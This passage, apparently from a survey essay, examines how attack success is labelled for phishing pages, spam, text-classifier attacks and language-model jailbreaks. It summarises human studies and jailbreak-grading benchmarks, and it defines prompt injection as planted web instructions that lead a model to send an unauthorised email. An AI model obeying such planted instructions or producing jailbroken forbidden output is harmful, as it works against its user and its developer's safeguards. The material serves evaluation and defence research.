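| Abusive message | Readers, or moderators applying a platform's rules | Readers no longer find it abusive |
| Forbidden output from a language model | Graders applying a written policy | The answer is no use for the forbidden purpose |

### A fake login page and its label

A fake PayPal page is phishing because someone other than PayPal runs it and collects the passwords. Its label therefore doesn't depend on what people think it is, unlike the label of a photograph. If nine out of ten people take the page for the real one, the majority has made the mistake the attacker wants. Their answers measure whether the attack works.

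A fake login page also has to function as a program. *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran pages that language models had generated and checked whether they captured and stored a victim's login details. Only 38.7% of the pages that displayed properly did so. Earlier studies had only inspected such pages for parts like a login form, which a page can have without saving a password. Sixty-one people also compared generated pages with the real ones side by side and rated their similarity at 2.02 out of 5 on average. That is a harsher test than a victim applies, since a victim sees only the fake. Nobody had altered these pages to evade a detector, so the figures don't measure evasion, but they show that a phishing page can fail in both appearance and function.

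### What people make of pages that passed a detector

Draganovic and colleagues obtained real phishing pages from a security company whose deep-learning detector had been unsure about them and whose analysts had confirmed they were phishing. They showed screenshots of 18 such pages and two genuine ones to 126 people, who thought they were answering a survey about website content. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a popular brand's webpage.

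The phishing pages received an average rating of about 4. The first, a copy of Instagram's login page, averaged about 4.8, while a crude imitation of Netflix near the end averaged about 3. Among the 103 German-speaking participants, 8 rated the Instagram page 3 or lower, and 61 rated the Netflix page that low. People with a strong interest in computing were no more suspicious than others of the first four pages, but they were clearly more suspicious of the last ten, which they rated 3.65 on average, compared with 4.10 for the others.

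Everyone saw the pages in the same order, with the most convincing ones first, so the study can't separate the effect of cruder pages from that of growing suspicion. The question was also deliberately vague, to avoid making people suspicious, so someone could agree that a screenshot shows a Netflix page without being willing to type a password into that page.

By contrast, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, told participants that the study was about phishing, which probably made them better at spotting it than they would be in ordinary life. The 470 participants were split into two equal groups, and each person judged 15 screenshots, one for each of 15 brands. Both groups saw seven genuine pages. The other eight were ordinary phishing pages for one group and phishing pages that had evaded a detector for the other. The researchers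 had altered four of the evasive pages to get past a detector of their own, and the other four were real phishing pages that had got past a commercial one.

Participants recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 62% of the evasive ones, and mistook 12–14% of the genuine pages for phishing. Recognition of the evasive pages varied widely with the kind of change. Participants recognised 85% of the pages with added typing errors, but only 50–56% of those with a new background, extra images at the bottom or a visible password, which is not significantly different from the rate for ordinary pages. They recognised 63% of the real evasive pages, but these were not altered versions of the ordinary ones, so the higher rate may only mean that their makers did cruder work.

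Some of these results would be hard to predict from any norm. Among the comments that Yuan and colleagues analysed, 74% of those on misspelt pages mentioned the errors, but only 4% of those on pages with a new background mentioned the background, even though a new background changes much more of the picture than a typing error does.

Yuan and colleagues point out that a phishing page must both pass the detector and fool a person, so its chance of success is the chance that it passes the detector multiplied by the chance that a person then believes it. Their detector caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages and people missed 49%, so an ordinary page succeeds about 0.02 × 0.49, or 1%, of the time. A misspelt page that has passed the detector succeeds 15% of the time, so it would be a mistake to count misspelt pages as failures because most people see through them. But an alteration that rarely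 evades the detector would help the attacker much less than the 15% suggests.

Knowing a brand well didn't help people in either study. Yuan and colleagues found slightly more mistakes about brands that participants visited often, and Draganovic and colleagues found that people who knew a brand agreed slightly more readily with its fakes (4.14 against 3.96). Participants in both studies saw only screenshots, without the message that would normally have brought them to the page.

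Recipients sometimes supply the label. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that recipients at five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every layer of security. Such reports are valuable because they come from real use, but they can't show how often people are deceived, because someone who believes a message has no reason to report it.

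### Spam and piracy, where obvious changes do no harm

A spammer can put an advertisement into a picture so that a filter that reads text will miss it. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real example and note that its maker built the whole picture from scratch. Because there is no original picture, there is no distance from it to measure and no earlier label to apply under the corrupted-instance definition. Someone has to label the new picture, and for spam the natural choice is the recipient. But recipients can disagree, as the Hotmail users did about what to mark, because an advertisement that one person asked for is spam to another.

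Video alone can't determine whether a stream of a boxing match should be labelled pirated, because a licensed broadcaster and a pirate may send out identical video. A matching program can identify the protected fight, but only the rights holder's records can confirm that the person streaming it has no permission. Similarly, a technician and a stalker may install the same remote-administration tool.

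Gilmer and colleagues also distinguish these cases by the onlooker's role. The viewers of a pirated match are on the attacker's side. When someone posts intimate images to harass the person in them, the people who see them are neutral, and the attack works as long as they can recognise the victim. Neither attack fails if people notice the alteration, so a study of the pirated video should test whether viewers can follow the match, rather than whether they think the video was tampered with. Gilmer and colleagues call their cases sketches and don't measure any of this.

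### Rewritten text that no longer means the same

Someone who rewords an insult to get it past a filter needs it to remain an insult. Replacing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so keeping most of the words does not guarantee that the sentence will still be insulting.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine published attacks that fool text classifiers by replacing words. They used short film and service reviews, which a classifier had to label positive or negative, and all the altered reviews had fooled it. Each of the 378 participants saw a mix of altered and unaltered reviews without knowing which was which. Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the unaltered ones.

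People disagreed with the copied label for 28.1% of the supposed successes, but they also disagreed with the label for 11.2% of unaltered reviews, so the first figure does not measure how many reviews changed meaning. That share can be estimated by assuming that people labelled the altered reviews that kept their meaning as reliably as unaltered ones. It is about 22% if the other reviews now clearly said the opposite. It is about 44% if they had become unreadable and people had to guess between two answers, since half of the guesses would match the old label by chance. Both estimates could be too high if the attacks succeeded mainly on reviews that were already ambiguous.

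With two of the attacks, people gave the original label only 55.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. For four others, the rate was above 84% and not significantly different from that for unaltered reviews. The number of replaced words had no measurable effect on whether people still gave the original label, so limiting it wouldn't have preserved the labels, at least for these attacks.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked participants whether a person had written each text or a computer had altered it. Participants suspected a computer in 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. The researchers argue that text like this is no real threat where people are involved. That is reasonable for a phishing email, which has to seem genuine, but an insult can hurt just as much when oddly worded. For abuse, the 71.9% matters more than the 60.3%. The researchers also say that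 the right criteria depend on the attacker's aim.

Automatic checking doesn't work well either. When participants compared altered reviews with the originals, they reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of them, while a grammar checker found errors of any kind in only 17.7%. All these results come from English reviews of up to 50 words. They may differ for abusive messages, which are often abusive because of a single word, so replacing that word could remove the offence.

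### A written policy as the reference

Nearly anyone can tell whether a film review is favourable, but whether a message is abusive can depend on who sent it and what was going on at the time. "You're dead tomorrow" is a threat from a stranger and a joke from a friend before a game of chess. Online platforms therefore write rules for moderators to apply.

Developers of language models similarly publish policies on what people may use the models for, train the models to refuse forbidden requests, and may add classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce forbidden material anyway. Researchers usually grade the answers with other programs, often language models.

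Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that many graders counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. They tried to reproduce one published success rate of 43% and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, covers six kinds of content that the policies of five providers all forbade. It scores an answer as

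score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse but rates only 0.1 on each quality scores 0.1, where a grader that looks only for refusals would give it full marks.

The researchers had five people rate 1,361 answers and used the median rating as the reference to check which grader was more accurate. A simple search for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT's grader overstated it by 0.01. Under this stricter grading, most published methods scored well below their reported success, though a few still worked very well.

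Methods that got past a model's refusals tended to make its answers worse. Researchers saw the same decline in a model without refusal training and in another model's answers to harmless exam questions, so reluctance to answer can't explain it. A degraded answer is somewhat like malware that has been altered to evade a detector but no longer runs.

A policy change can also change the correct label for a text. Souly and colleagues mention that OpenAI had lifted a ban on military uses of its models, so the same answer on a military subject could be a violation one month and acceptable the next. The label "horse" on a photograph does not depend on a policy in this way.

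Graders that go beyond looking for refusals still differ on which attacks succeeded, even when their overall success rates are close. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six of them on the same two sets of answers that people had labelled. One set contained 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and people considered 73 (22%) successful. The most accurate grader, JADES, splits each request into parts and scores them separately, while JailbreakBench's grader gives a single overall verdict. From the error rates that Mu reports, JADES would have counted about 77 successes (23%) and JailbreakBench's grader about 85 (26%). But about 30 of those 85 were answers that people considered failures, and JailbreakBench's grader missed about 18 of the 73 that people considered successful.

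The human labels are also open to doubt. In Mu's other set, three people sorted answers into failed, partly successful and successful, and they didn't always agree. Mu counted partial successes as successes, so a grader that rejected a partly successful answer was marked wrong, though it would have been marked right under a stricter rule. Each set also came from a team that had developed one of the graders under test, which could have favoured that grader, although JADES did best on both.

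### Are these problems harder than norm-bounded images?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacks has become harder to do well since it turned from image classifiers to language models. With images, they say, success is fairly easy to define as a small change that makes the classifier get the picture wrong. With language models, "harmful" has no formal definition, and even people can struggle to apply it, because someone without expertise can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

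They also argue that the norm ball, despite its faults, let researchers compare defences on equal terms by fixing which inputs an attacker was permitted to use. An attack on a picture of a cat is only interesting if the picture still shows a cat, so it made sense to stay near the original. Forbidden output from a language model is forbidden whatever the input was, so there is no original to stay close to, and researchers almost always let the attacker submit anything.

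This also makes a failed attack less informative. An image attack can follow the gradient, but a text attack has to choose among separate words, and its objective is vague. Rando and colleagues cite evidence that people working by hand still found worse failures than automatic searches did, so a defence that survives an automatic search may be much weaker than it looks.

A defence that filters output with a program similar to the grader can score almost perfectly by removing only the answers the grader would have caught. The same problem arises when malware detectors are trained on antivirus verdicts and tested against other antivirus verdicts. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a later team may be testing a different system under the same name.

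Rando and colleagues raise several objections to their own position. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real ones. This seems partly right, and it fits their advice to use well-defined smaller problems when the aim is scientific understanding and to show attacks on messy real systems when the harm is clear.

Another objection is that preventing a forbidden output should be simpler than classifying pictures. An image classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, but a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. The authors reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. The authors answer that this is progress in the average case, and that most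 models still produced harmful output under attack. They accept that layers of safeguards protect users but warn that complicated, secretive systems are harder for outsiders to test.

Their contrast makes success against an image classifier look easier to define than it is. The definition is simple only if the evaluator copies the original label to the altered picture, and hundreds of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network no longer showed what that label said. Some attacks on language models, meanwhile, have clear goals. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that success can often be measured directly, for example by checking whether the model sent an unauthorised email. The set of permitted inputs is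 still unbounded and the search still difficult, but no grader has to decide what counts as harmful.

### Dividing cases by domain or by source of the label

Jailbreaks and prompt injections can target the same model through the same kind of input, but their success is measured differently. Deciding whether a jailbreak worked requires judging the output against a policy, while a record of what the model did may be enough to show that a prompt injection worked. Dividing attacks into images, text and programs would group these two together, and would also group phishing pages with photographs of horses. An evaluator who followed that division might label a fake PayPal page by majority vote among viewers, even though the page is fake whether or not they recognize it.

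The cases are better sorted by where their labels come from. People decide what a blurry photograph shows by looking at it, and whether a review is favourable by reading it. Other labels require investigation, such as who runs a login page, whether a broadcaster has a licence, whether a program encrypts files, or the species of some snakes in ImageNet. Labelling abuse and forbidden output also requires a rule, and two careful graders with different rules can give different answers without either misreading the text. After an attack, the altered input should be checked according to the source of its label, by showing it to people, investigating it again, or applying the same version of the rule.

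The domain still determines what an attacker can change. Pixels can vary independently, while replacing a word can reverse a sentence's meaning and removing a command can stop a program from working. For attacks that depend on people, even a correct label doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. A misspelt copy of a bank's login page is phishing whether it deceives 15% of its visitors or half of them, but the difference matters to the bank's customers.
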